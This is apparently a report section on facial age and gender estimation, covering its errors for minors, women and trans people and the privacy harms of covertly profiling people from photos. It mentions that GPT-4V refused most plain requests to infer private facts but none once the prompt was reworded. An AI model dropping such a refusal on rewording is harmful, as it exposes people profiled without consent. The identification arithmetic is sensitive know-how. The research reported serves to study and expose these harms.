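Grübl and Lallie tested DEX on 327 faces of people aged 0 to 20. Its average error was 14 years for newborns but only 1.79 years for 17-year-olds. Investigators can recognise a small child without help and struggle most with ages 10 to 17, so DEX was most accurate within the age range where they need help. However, the percentages in the results imply that only 19 of the photos showed 17-year-olds, and that DEX came within a year of the true age for 10 of them. Overestimating a 17-year-old's age by one year would classify a minor as an adult.

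Grübl and Lallie also interviewed two investigators from West Midlands Police and two academics. The investigators wanted software that returns an age range with probabilities rather than a single age, partly because nobody presenting evidence in court relies on one age value. They also pointed out that abusers often cover their victims' faces and that many pictures are blurred, so methods based on the face don't work on them.

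An estimate can help to sort this material, but it cannot prove anyone's age. If the software estimates that one person is 17 and another is 19, the difference is well within its normal error, and the first person may be older. Anda and colleagues do not expect such tools to replace trained investigators, because courts require expert testimony. People are also unreliable at judging teenagers' ages from their faces, so the best way to establish someone's age is to identify them and find their date of birth.

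### NIST's "Challenge 25" tests

Shops and websites that estimate customers' ages allow for errors near 18 by setting a higher "challenge age", often 25. Anyone estimated to be 25 or over may go ahead, and everyone else has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. A 17-year-old then gets through only if the software overestimates their age by eight years or more.

NIST calls it a false positive when someone under the legal age gets an estimate at or above the challenge age. It is the same kind of mistake as a false adult, but with the cut-off at 25 instead of 18, so NIST's rates are not comparable with those of Ren and colleagues. The table below gives the false positive rates of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues' report, on good photos from immigration offices:

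| True age | Lowest rate | Middle algorithm | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 20 (where the legal age is 21) | 10.2% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

Even with a seven-year buffer, the worst algorithm let through more than half of the 17-year-olds. The rates also depend heavily on who is tested. With the middle algorithm, the rate for a test of only 14-year-olds would be less than a quarter of the rate for a test of only 17-year-olds.

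The best results have improved. The lowest rate for 17-year-olds was 4.7 percent in the first edition, from May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*. Biometric Update reported that a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest rate in the 15 May 2026 edition, at 1.7 percent. The margin of error is ±1 percentage point, so this is not clearly better than the 1.9 percent of August 2025.

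Average error is a poor guide here too. On the immigration office photos, newer algorithms from ROC and Neurotechnology both had an MAE of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24, but ROC's let through 6.8 percent of 17-year-olds and Neurotechnology's let through 16.9 percent. NIST also tested software that returns only a yes or no for a given age limit. It did no better than comparing an ordinary age estimate with the limit.

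Poorer photos can make the rates much worse, though not for every algorithm. Dermalog's first entry let through 13 percent of 17-year-olds on the office photos and 33 percent on webcam photos from border crossings. The rate for Unissey's algorithm fell from 19 to 13 percent.

A higher challenge age stops more minors but inconveniences more adults. According to NIST figures reported by PPC Land, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 reduced the false positive rate of one company's algorithm from 2.9 to 0.3 percent, but increased the share of adults who had to prove their age from 8.2 to 19.9 percent.

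Estimators also have trouble telling younger teenagers from older ones. In NIST's October 2024 results, a Yoti algorithm was among the top two at placing 13- to 16-year-olds in that age group, and it did so correctly 57 percent of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The UK regulator Ofcom has also noted that few products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, PPC Land reports.

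### Why the buffer does not work for covert profiling

The buffer works because there is a second check. If Emil tried to buy a knife, the shop would ask for his identity card because his estimated age, 18, is below 25. A woman of 23 whose estimate is 21 would also have to show hers, and the mistake would delay her by half a minute. Both would know that the software had estimated their age, and both could leave.

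Someone who profiles strangers from their photos cannot ask for proof of age without revealing what they are doing. If they use 18 as the cut-off, they record Emil as an adult, and he has no chance to correct the error. If they use 25, they learn only that he may be a minor, which they could already see from the photo.

A buffer also cannot pick out minors, because it is designed to identify people who are almost certainly adults and leaves everyone else undecided. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are minors and 2,500 are aged 18 to 24. Even perfect software would put all 2,600 below a challenge age of 25, and only 4 percent of them would be minors. Police can work through such a group because they have trained staff to review the pictures and legal means of identifying people, which private investigators and automated tools usually lack.

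NIST's low error rates do not apply to profiling either, since a profiling tool is more likely to run a free model on whatever picture the account shows. A buffer may not compensate for a model that misjudges nearly every minor. If Emil kept the beach photo as his profile picture for three years, a tool that estimated the age in it perfectly would still list him as a minor at 19.

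## Whose gender and age do they get wrong most often?

Gender classifiers misread women more often than men, and some of the popular free ones do worst on Black women. In the best-known test on trans people, commercial services misclassified about three in ten trans men and had no correct label for non-binary people. Age estimates tend to be furthest off for small children and people over 70.

### Gender accuracy today

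Free gender classifiers differ widely in accuracy. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared three of them on 739 real portraits. FairFace returned the labelled gender for 97.0 percent, InsightFace for 86.7 percent and DeepFace for 81.5 percent. Always answering "female" would score around 50 percent. The portraits are studio photos from the Chicago Face Database, so DeepFace would probably do no better on Instagram photos.

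In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested the same three classifiers on 26,400 generated faces of Asian, Black and White men and women. They made the faces with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding words such as "happy" or "untrustworthy" to most of the prompts. The classifiers got women's gender wrong more often than men's, especially for women generated with a negative word. InsightFace and DeepFace did worst on Black women. The study treated the gender in the prompt as the correct answer, so some of the errors may come from the image generator.

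General-purpose models identify gender fairly well. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept images, sound and video as well as text. On pictures from Casual Conversations, a video collection made for fairness testing, they got gender right for 95 to 99 percent of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash misread 7 of 120 women and 1 of 120 men. Together, the four models made 23 errors on women and 9 on men, too few to rank the models. On the second edition of the collection, Microsoft's Phi-4 fell to 48.8 percent, about the same as guessing, while the other three stayed above 94 percent.

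### *Gender Shades*

The concern about darker-skinned women goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Earlier tests could hardly have found the problem. In 2015, NIST evaluated gender classifiers on close to a million visa photos and mugshots, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and their populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six steps. The study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran three commercial services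 on the portraits, with these error rates:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy of 88 to 94 percent doesn't show how uneven the errors were. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the people tested but accounted for more than 60 percent of the errors.

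To check whether poorer photos from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photos alone, where pose and lighting were consistent and both skin groups were well represented. Microsoft's service misclassified the gender of 23.8 percent of the darker women in these photos and made no errors on men or lighter women.

The companies improved their services quickly. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent at Microsoft, 4.1 percent at Face++ and 17.0 percent at IBM. Amazon's service, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 percent for the same group.

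*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) still quotes the 34.7 percent figure in the present tense, although it describes an IBM product that no longer exists. The 2018 study is good evidence that a high overall score can hide a large gap between groups, but it is little guide to the error rate of any tool an investigator would run today.

### Trans and non-binary people

*Gender Shades* labelled the politicians by name, title and appearance, and its authors acknowledged that two labels do not cover transgender identities. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, used people's own words instead. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. They kept only clear pictures with one largely visible face and no heavy filter, so the conditions were easier than in ordinary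 OSINT work. The table gives the share of photos for which four services returned the matching gender:

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
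| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The zeros occur because each service could return only two answers, male or female. All the services labelled one person female, although that person had written that their page was a non-binary zone and asked readers not to call them "she". Microsoft's service also labelled a bearded trans man female. Some services attach a probability to the label, but it gives little warning of an error because it never fell below 0.5 for the chosen gender.

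Adding photos of trans men to the training data would probably raise the 70.5 percent, but Keyes (2018) argues in *The Misgendering Machines* that this would not solve the problem. Keyes read 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017. About 95 percent treated gender as having two values, 72 percent treated it as unchangeable, and 60 percent treated it as based on the body. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture labelled female showed "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be trans.

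Keyes argues that when mistakes fall mainly on one group, they amount to discrimination, even if the group is small and every algorithm makes mistakes. Keyes adds that trans people already face the same mistake in most other systems. Adding more trans people to the data, or more gender classes, would not solve the problem in Keyes's view, because the software would still assign a gender from outside. Keyes holds that being trans means a person's own knowledge of their gender counts for more than what others assumed, so a "trans-inclusive" system that assigns gender without consent is a contradiction in terms.

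*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) describes a test in which a vision-language model could label people in generated pictures "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". The model labelled 332 of 5,675,715 people "nonbinary". Generated people have no gender identity, so there is no correct number to compare this with. But the model could only apply the label based on visible signs, and many non-binary people show none.

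Keyes's last argument applies to software that claims to detect gender identity. A developer can avoid it by claiming only to describe how a face looks, as Clarifai did when it called its output "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine".

### When is a perceived category enough?

Two-way gender labels can be acceptable for counting large groups. Wei and colleagues defend using them in their study because the faces are synthetic and they are counting how many look male or female. Researchers who correct opinion counts on Twitter also do not need to be right about any one user.

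They do need to know how the errors are distributed. If s is the true share of women in a group, e_w the error rate for women and e_m the error rate for men, the software will report

measured share = s(1 − e_w) + (1 − s)e_m

If half the people in a darker-skinned group are women, software with IBM's 2017 error rates would label 65.3 percent of the women and 12.0 percent of the men as women. The measured share of women would be 0.5 × 0.653 + 0.5 × 0.120, or about 39 percent. For a lighter-skinned group that is also half women, it would be about 47 percent. A researcher could therefore report a difference between the two groups that the software had created. The researcher could calculate the true 50 percent from the measured share, but only by knowing the error rates for both women and men for this kind of person and photo. Even the corrected figure would leave out non-binary people.

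A perceived category can also help to describe a stranger. If a journalist wants to identify someone in a video, the description "a man of about 60" can help other searchers, as long as most of them would also see a man. More specific labels may work better. University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that Scheuerman's team would like companies to drop gender and keep to labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", which a searcher can check against the picture. When tested on Scheuerman, who is a man, two systems disagreed about his gender.

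The defence is much weaker for profiling a named person. A later reader who sees "gender: female" beside a name will take it as a fact about the person, because nothing shows that it describes one photo. Yang and colleagues' test on X profiles showed that the face also adds little to what a named account already reveals. Keyes recommends relying on what people say about themselves, such as the pronouns in their biography. There is no good reason to prefer the classifier when it contradicts these statements.

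Quaresmini and Zanotti note that when one person misgenders another in conversation, the other can object and the speaker can change their mind. They propose building the same step into the software by letting users correct its output. This could work at a shop's screen, but it cannot work when the people in the pictures do not know that anyone is classifying them.

### Age errors by sex, birthplace and skin tone

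NIST breaks down its age results by sex and region of birth. In the first edition, from 2024, errors were almost always larger for women than for men. The gaps between regions have since narrowed among the newest commercial algorithms. Biometric Update reports that in the edition of 15 May 2026, Innovatrics' MAE for men and women from East Africa fell below 3.5 years, the level above which NIST colours a result yellow. Cognitec also reduced its error for East African women.

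Whether men or women fare worse can depend on the measure. In the May edition, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly held back 12.8 percent of men who were old enough to pass an age check, compared with 6.0 percent of women. These errors are called false negatives.

Region of birth is also only a rough guide to appearance. For example, a woman born in Nairobi to Indian parents counts as East African. These results also come from companies that submit new versions to NIST and can see where their models fall short. Nobody submits new versions of an age model that its developers released years ago and stopped updating.

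There is much less evidence for VLMs. *VLAgeBench* mentions disparities between demographic groups but gives no error figures for them. Elobaid found clear differences between ethnic groups in another task, deciding whether two photos show the same person. Gemini was right for 80.1 percent of pairs showing Asian women and 94.5 percent of pairs showing Black women or White men. These figures measure face recognition, so they don't show how accurately Gemini estimates age. It is still largely unknown whether VLMs misjudge the ages of darker-skinned people more often.

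### The youngest and the oldest

Age itself makes a large difference. Elobaid counted an estimate as correct if it came within five years of the true age. These are some of the results on Casual Conversations, with 120 samples in each age group:

| True age | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 74% | 61% | 58% |
| 30–39 | 48% | 64% | 67% | 43% |
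| 40–49 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 22% |
| 50–59 | 56% | 53% | 28% | 38% |
| 70 and over | 40% | 32% | 8% | 13% |

All four models did worse on people over 70 than on people under 30, and the three downloadable ones did much worse. Qwen estimated an age of 60 for 65 percent of the oldest group, which is at least ten years too low for anyone in it. The downloadable models were small versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer new, so current models may do better.

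At the youngest ages, a model that is off by a few years can mistake a baby for a schoolchild. *VLAgeBench* measured errors both in years and as a percentage of true age. On UTKFace, which covers ages 0 to 116, GPT-4o was off by an average of 4.9 years, or 18 percent, and LLaMA 3.2 Vision by 7.6 years, or 67 percent. LLaMA's percentage is probably so high because it overestimated the ages of many small children. Estimating a one-year-old to be four is an error of 3 years, or 300 percent.

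FairFace also seems to be less accurate on children. Wei and colleagues report that it identified the correct age group for 86 percent of faces in a collection without children or adolescents, and for 73 percent across three collections, two of which include them. Those two collections also contain rougher photos, so the children may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the errors are uneven

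Training data is the most obvious cause. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 86.2 percent of the people in Adience, the dataset Levi and Hassner used for their age and gender networks, had lighter skin. A network trained on few darker-skinned women has little chance to learn how their faces vary.

Uneven data also pulls age estimates towards the middle. Suppose a face could equally well belong to someone of 65 or 80, and the training photos contain four people of 65 for every one of 80. A model that averages over the possibilities, as DEX does, will estimate 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80 = 68 years. That is 3 years too high if the person is 65 and 12 years too low if the person is 80. This keeps the average error on similar photos low but makes the error larger for the rarer group. The same effect makes the software overestimate babies' ages.

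Skin colour may not directly cause the gender errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a later study by Muthukumar and colleagues, which found that neither skin type nor hair length predicted the errors on darker-skinned women. The eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most, which suggests that the software had partly learned to use make-up as a cue. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite other work in which hairstyle was crucial. The studies used different systems, so both findings may be true.

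In Scheuerman and colleagues' examples, make-up did not always go with a female label. Microsoft's image labels for a trans man wearing eyeliner and red lipstick included "woman", while those for a trans woman wearing fuchsia lipstick included "boy".

Labels are another source of error. When annotators guess gender from a photo, the network learns their assumptions, and if other annotators label the test photos in the same way, the test will count those assumptions as correct. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, criticise the makers of face databases for paying too little attention to how they define race and gender, which makes the databases harder to trust. Age labels guessed by crowd workers have the same weakness, because groups whose age people tend to misjudge will be mislabelled.

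Cameras add to the problem because their default settings often suit lighter skin, according to Buolamwini and Gebru. Darker faces may therefore be underexposed and lose detail before the software receives them. Official portraits largely avoid this, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photos.

### What companies withdrew and what remains

Several large companies have stopped offering these estimates. In 2019, Google's image service had no gender classifier, but it attached labels such as "lady" to pictures. Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in February 2020, saying that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face analysis in June 2020, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

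Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering estimates of age and gender, along with emotion, hair and make-up. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers lost it a year later. The company said the estimates could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It made an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Better accuracy would not have removed these concerns, and Microsoft's gender classifier was already one of the best, judging by its 2018 results.

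Amazon kept both outputs. In its documentation, it warns customers that the gender label describes appearance, not identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. Amazon has little means of checking how customers use the label. Scrape Creators, for instance, resells Rekognition's estimates for any social media profile a customer names.

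The withdrawals did not affect free software. DeepFace, InsightFace, FairFace and MiVOLO are still available to download, and so are VLMs that will answer a question about someone's age or gender. A company can switch off an online service for everyone, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

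## What can happen to people whose photos are profiled without their knowledge?

People have used photos found online to stalk a singer, expose women to their families and name strangers in front of millions of viewers. They did this with face search engines or by looking closely at the picture. An age and gender estimate rarely identifies anyone on its own, but it can do more damage when someone combines it with a name, a neighbourhood or a job. Several of the harms that critics describe are supported by argument but not yet by a documented case.

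### How far age and gender narrow a search

Suppose an investigator has a list of 10,000 people with their ages and genders, and the older man in Lena's beach photo is on it. The investigator runs MiVOLO on the man's face to narrow the list. Information theory measures this narrowing in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so three bits would reduce 10,000 people to 1,250.

To keep the calculation simple, assume that the ages on the list spread evenly over 80 years and that the model's errors follow a bell curve. Their average size is 5.1 years, as MiVOLO's was in Ren and colleagues' comparison, which corresponds to a standard deviation σ of 6.4 years. The age estimate then gives

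log₂(80) − log₂(σ√(2πe)) = 6.3 − 4.7 = 1.6 bits

where e is about 2.718. The first term is the uncertainty about the man's age before the estimate, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the people on the list are men and the gender label is right 97 percent of the time, gender adds

1 + 0.97 log₂(0.97) + 0.03 log₂(0.03) = 0.8 bits

A gender label that was always right would add 1 bit. Together, the age and gender estimates give 2.4 bits, which reduces the 10,000 candidates to about 1,900. The investigator might see "58, male" and keep all the men aged 46 to 70. That would leave almost 1,600 people, with an 8 percent chance that the right man has been excluded.

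InsightFace is less accurate, with an average error of 11.7 years, so the same formula gives only 0.4 bits for age. The formula ignores the ends of the age range, where an estimate is more informative because nobody on the list is younger than 0 or older than 80. Allowing for this raises the results to about 1.8 bits for MiVOLO and 0.9 for InsightFace, so InsightFace's age estimate would not quite halve the list. Either model's estimate would narrow a list of students less, because they are nearly all the same age.

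An exact date of birth reveals far more than an estimated age. Eighty years contain about 29,200 dates, so knowing the right one gives 14.8 bits of information. Together with gender, it would usually single out one person among 10,000. Latanya Sweeney calculated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63 percent in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006). When Golle replaced the full date with the year of birth, the share fell to 0.2 percent, and an age estimate is less precise than a year of birth.

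Even vague age and gender estimates can help to identify someone, and they are more useful once other clues have shortened the list. For example, if a street sign in the background places a man in a district of 5,000 people, in a state of 39 million, the sign provides about 13 bits of information. Estimates of his age and gender then reduce the 5,000 to about 950, and if his jacket shows a job that one person in 200 has, about five candidates remain. This calculation treats the clues as independent, which they rarely are. If most people with that job are men of about his age, the age and gender estimates add little.

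### Face search engines

A face search engine can skip most of this narrowing. The best known is PimEyes, which two programmers founded in Poland in 2017 and a Georgian businessman now owns. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Koever, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how it works. The user uploads a photo and ticks a few boxes to accept the terms. The software takes facial measurements, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, and turns them into a compact numerical description called a template. It then compares the template with those of billions of faces that PimEyes has already found on the web. A few seconds later, the user sees similar faces with links to the pages where they appear.

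In Germany, a subscription for up to 75 searches a day costs €32.90 a month, which is less than two cents per search if the whole allowance is used.

PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, the company's home page, advertises a search across more than 10 billion images in under five seconds. It gives the accuracy as 99.5 percent in one place and 98 percent in another, so neither figure is much use. In a small independent test described in InsideHook's *You Can Now Search Faces on the Internet With Disturbing Accuracy*, *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill submitted the faces of a dozen colleagues. PimEyes found photos of all of them, including photos they had never seen and photos in which they wore sunglasses. Journalists probably have more photos online than most people, so the success rate for a random stranger may be lower.

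PimEyes presents itself as a way to find pictures of one's own face, but users can upload anyone's. Michigan Public (2023) describes TikTok videos, some with many millions of views, in which people used PimEyes and other search tools to identify strangers, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. TikTok's rules ban personal information that could lead to stalking, but the video about the cameraman was still online when Michigan Public published its story.

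Leaving social media may not be enough to stay out of PimEyes's index. PimEyes has said it does not collect pictures from social media sites, yet images from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube have appeared in its results, according to DeepLearning.AI's *face recognition for the masses*. A face can also enter the index through someone else's page, as Tomas's might through his bowling club's page.

PimEyes returns web pages, not names, but the pages often contain a name, which can be used to find much more information. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a test in which an AI service was given only a person's name and asked to summarise what was publicly available. It returned the person's gender and nationality, parts of several email addresses and phone numbers, likely locations, colleagues, hobbies and daily routines.

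### Other private facts in a photo

VLMs can infer much more than age and gender, and they do not always need a face. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. They favoured pictures of rooms and belongings, and more than 90 percent of their 554 labels came from pictures that showed no part of a person. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a football team's logo on the wall of a student room and concluded that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

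Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, studied sets of photos instead of single ones. They recruited 251 volunteers, who each supplied ten pictures and the true answers to 12 questions about themselves. Their system, HolmesEye, uses a VLM to describe each photo and look for connections between photos, and a language model to draw conclusions and ask the VLM about whatever is still missing. These are some of the scores from the two studies, out of 100:

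| Private fact | GPT-4V on single Reddit photos | HolmesEye on ten photos per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Age | 74.4 | 96.1 |
| Where the person lives | 87.0 | 96.3 |
| Occupation | 77.4 | 94.3 |
| Income | 46.3 | 93.6 |

The income scores in the two columns are far apart, but they aren't directly comparable because the studies scored guesses differently. Tömekçe and colleagues marked each income category right or wrong, while Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a cautious guess in the middle of the scale could still score well. Liu and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to grade answers on age, region and occupation, and the scores in the table come from a version of HolmesEye built on the same model.

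Both studies also used photos that made the task easier. Liu and colleagues asked the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their circumstances. Tömekçe and colleagues kept only the facts that a human labeller could work out from the picture, so their overall accuracy of 77.6 percent applies to those facts, not to all the private facts about a random Reddit user. Their location score also counts the right country as correct even when the label was more exact. GPT-4V got the city or state right in 58 percent of cases, and letting it zoom in on details added about 6 percentage points.

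On the other hand, both studies used models that are now old. Tömekçe and colleagues found that more generally capable models also inferred more private facts, so current models would probably infer more.

Scores also rose with more photos. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without the rest of HolmesEye, scored 62.2 with five photos per person, 72.5 with seven and 79.7 with ten. An eleventh photo added only 0.4 points. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites other studies in which combining clues from several pictures produced increasingly detailed profiles. Someone who carefully checks each post before sharing it can therefore still reveal information through the album as a whole.

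The low cost may matter as much as the accuracy. Tömekçe and colleagues spent about 40 hours labelling their photos by hand, which they valued at $1,400. GPT-4V processed the same photos in five minutes for $12. It refused 54.5 percent of their plain requests, but none after they reworded the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared HolmesEye with 50 educated volunteers, who could use search engines. HolmesEye averaged 90.5 points and took less than three and a half minutes per person, compared with 75.5 points and eleven and a half minutes for the volunteers. Its lead was smallest on basic facts such as age and sex, and largest on income, occupation and spending power.

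In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely models can work out where a photo was taken. "Doxing" means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address. They took 500 photos themselves in California, so the models could not have seen them during training. In many, they posed as ordinary users might, such as for a selfie outside a house. The models received only the pictures, without location data.

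GPT-5 placed 22 percent of the photos within 564 metres of the right spot when given three guesses, the distance at which Californian law treats a location as sensitive. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre, so a correct answer usually identifies a neighbourhood rather than a specific home. The seven reasoning models tested averaged 15 percent with three guesses and 12 percent with one, about twice the accuracy of untrained people. The researchers deliberately included clues such as house numbers and number plates, which makes the task easier than it would be with many holiday photos. The models were less accurate on photos taken at private homes than on photos of people in public places.

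People shown these inferences about themselves find some of them convincing. In *Through Their Eyes* (2025), 17 social media users looked at what VLMs inferred from their videos. Fourteen said the models were good at working out locations and activities, for instance from a local snack or a festival in someone's home town. Seven mentioned income, which one model appeared to guess from furniture style, and they considered such guesses less reliable.

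### Choosing women or children as targets

Software that stores an age and gender with every face can list all the women in a collection, or everyone who looks under 18. Someone who wants any woman to harass could use such a list, and would hardly be hindered if it missed 3 percent of them. Errors are a bigger problem in an investigation, because a journalist looking for one particular woman won't find her if the software labels her male.

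In documented cases, people have targeted women through their photos without needing an age or gender model. In 2016, users of the Russian image board Dvach identified women who had appeared in pornography by running their pictures through FindFace, which at the time searched profiles on the social network VKontakte. They used the matches to expose the women to friends and relatives.

More recently, an AI image generator left 1,099,985 image and video files open to anyone online. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, reports that nearly all the files in a small sample were pornographic. The exposed files included "nudify" face swaps, which put a real person's face on a naked body. Users could have chosen the faces by eye, so an estimator would only have made the choice faster.

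The risk that someone will use age estimators to pick out children has so far been argued but not demonstrated. The models' weakness at telling teenagers from adults offers little protection, because an offender could still find some children even if the models missed others.

### Stalking

In 2019, a man in Japan enlarged selfies of the singer Ena Matsuoka until he could see a railway station reflected in her eyes. He recognised the station without using AI, waited for her there, followed her home and assaulted her. Luo and colleagues photographed reflections in car bodies and windows to test whether models could now do something similar. Even with three guesses, the reasoning models placed only about 6 percent of these pictures within 564 metres of where they were taken, so a patient stalker may still be better at this than the software.

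Face search also makes it easier to stalk strangers, because a stalker can start with a photo of someone on a train and no name. AlgorithmWatch describes people who help each other identify, harass and stalk others, and cases in which people published protesters' personal details. Koever reports a warning from the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, that PimEyes invites stalking and intimidation without the victims' knowledge. The warning is reasonable, but it describes a risk and doesn't include a count of victims.

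Age and gender estimates play a small part in stalking. A stalker who has seen the victim already knows roughly how old they are, and a face search, a street sign or a regular jogging route is much more useful for finding them.

### Tailored deception

Walkow and Pöhn's framework passes its findings to a text generator, which drafts messages that an attacker could send. An estimated age and gender could help the attacker choose a message's subject and tone, for example by writing to Tomas about a pension and to Emil about a computer game. Liu and colleagues also say that photo profiles are likely to be used for targeted phishing, meaning fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, but they did not test this.

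Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested personalised phishing, though not with photos, on 101 volunteers split into four groups. One group received emails that a language model had written after searching the web for information about each person. In this group, 54 percent clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for a generic message was 12 percent, but that message was also cruder, so not all of the difference comes from personal details.

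There is therefore good evidence that automated profiles can make deception more effective, but how much an age or gender estimate contributes is unknown. A wrong estimate does the sender little harm. If the software estimates that a 30-year-old man is 60, he ignores a strange email about pensions and the sender moves on to the next address.

### Wrong labels that stay in a file

Mistakes harm the person in the photo more, especially when the estimate is saved as a record. Suppose a tool processes the beach photo from 2014 and stores Emil's birth year as 1996 because he looked 18. He was born in 1998, so the file will overstate his age by two years for as long as it exists. In 2015, it gives his age as 19 when he is 17.

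Wrong guesses about wealth can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to place people in higher social and economic classes than they belonged to. Hypothetically, a fraudster who bought such profiles might mistake people for wealthy, and so might a landlord or a tax office.

People whose images are profiled can be publicly misidentified. In March 2022, the Russian embassy in London posted a video of a woman who said she was in the besieged Ukrainian city of Mariupol. Half an hour later, the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess tweeted that she was a woman from the Russian town of Magadan. According to AlgorithmWatch, he relied on a PimEyes result and a confidence score from a Microsoft service. Both were misleading, and he later posted that the match was wrong.

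Other people could challenge Van Ess's mistake, and he could correct it, because he made it in public rather than in a private file. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, another face search service, lets users search mugshots and sex-offender websites. Someone wrongly matched to a lookalike on one of these sites could lose a date, a flat or a job without learning why.

### Self-censorship

People may post less, or stay away from a demonstration, if they expect strangers to identify and profile them. The European Parliament made a similar argument when it pushed for a ban on certain face databases. Koever writes that it warned that face search engines could strengthen the feeling of mass surveillance.

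Face search may plausibly discourage people from posting photos, though the closest evidence is about government surveillance. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Reading about terrorism is legal, so some readers probably stopped because they were afraid of how it would look. Penney's study cannot show how large the effect of face search on posting photos would be.

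Unlike the other harms, self-censorship depends on what people believe, so even repeated profiling will not change the behaviour of someone who doesn't know it exists. Someone who has read about profiling, however, may stop posting even if nobody has ever looked at their account.

### The ClarityCheck exposure

Face lookup services create another risk, because they collect the photos their users upload. ClarityCheck, a US-registered company, invites customers to upload a photo to find the person's name and social media profiles. In August 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported that a cloud database connected to the service had been open to anyone, without a password or encryption.

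The database held 9,042,977 image files (450.2 gigabytes), according to Information Security Buzz. Most were in folders called "faces" and "profiles". The pictures Fowler looked at showed adults, teenagers and children, and included profile pictures, screenshots and photographs of paper prints. The files showed fewer than nine million people because some were cropped or resized copies of others, as 9to5Mac notes.

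Many of these people probably did not know that ClarityCheck had their picture. Customers must confirm that they have permission to upload a photo, but Fowler strongly doubted that they have it, since people seldom need help to identify themselves or someone they already know. The company promises in its terms to delete files automatically after 14 days. Some files had older dates, though the dates alone do not show why the files were still there.

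ClarityCheck objected to the description "publicly exposed" because visitors needed a web address that search engines did not list. This defence is weak because Fowler found the address in the source code of a public page. Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026) adds that ClarityCheck closed the database only after *WIRED* contacted it in July, although Fowler had warned it earlier. ClarityCheck thanked Fowler and said it had acted to protect its users' data.

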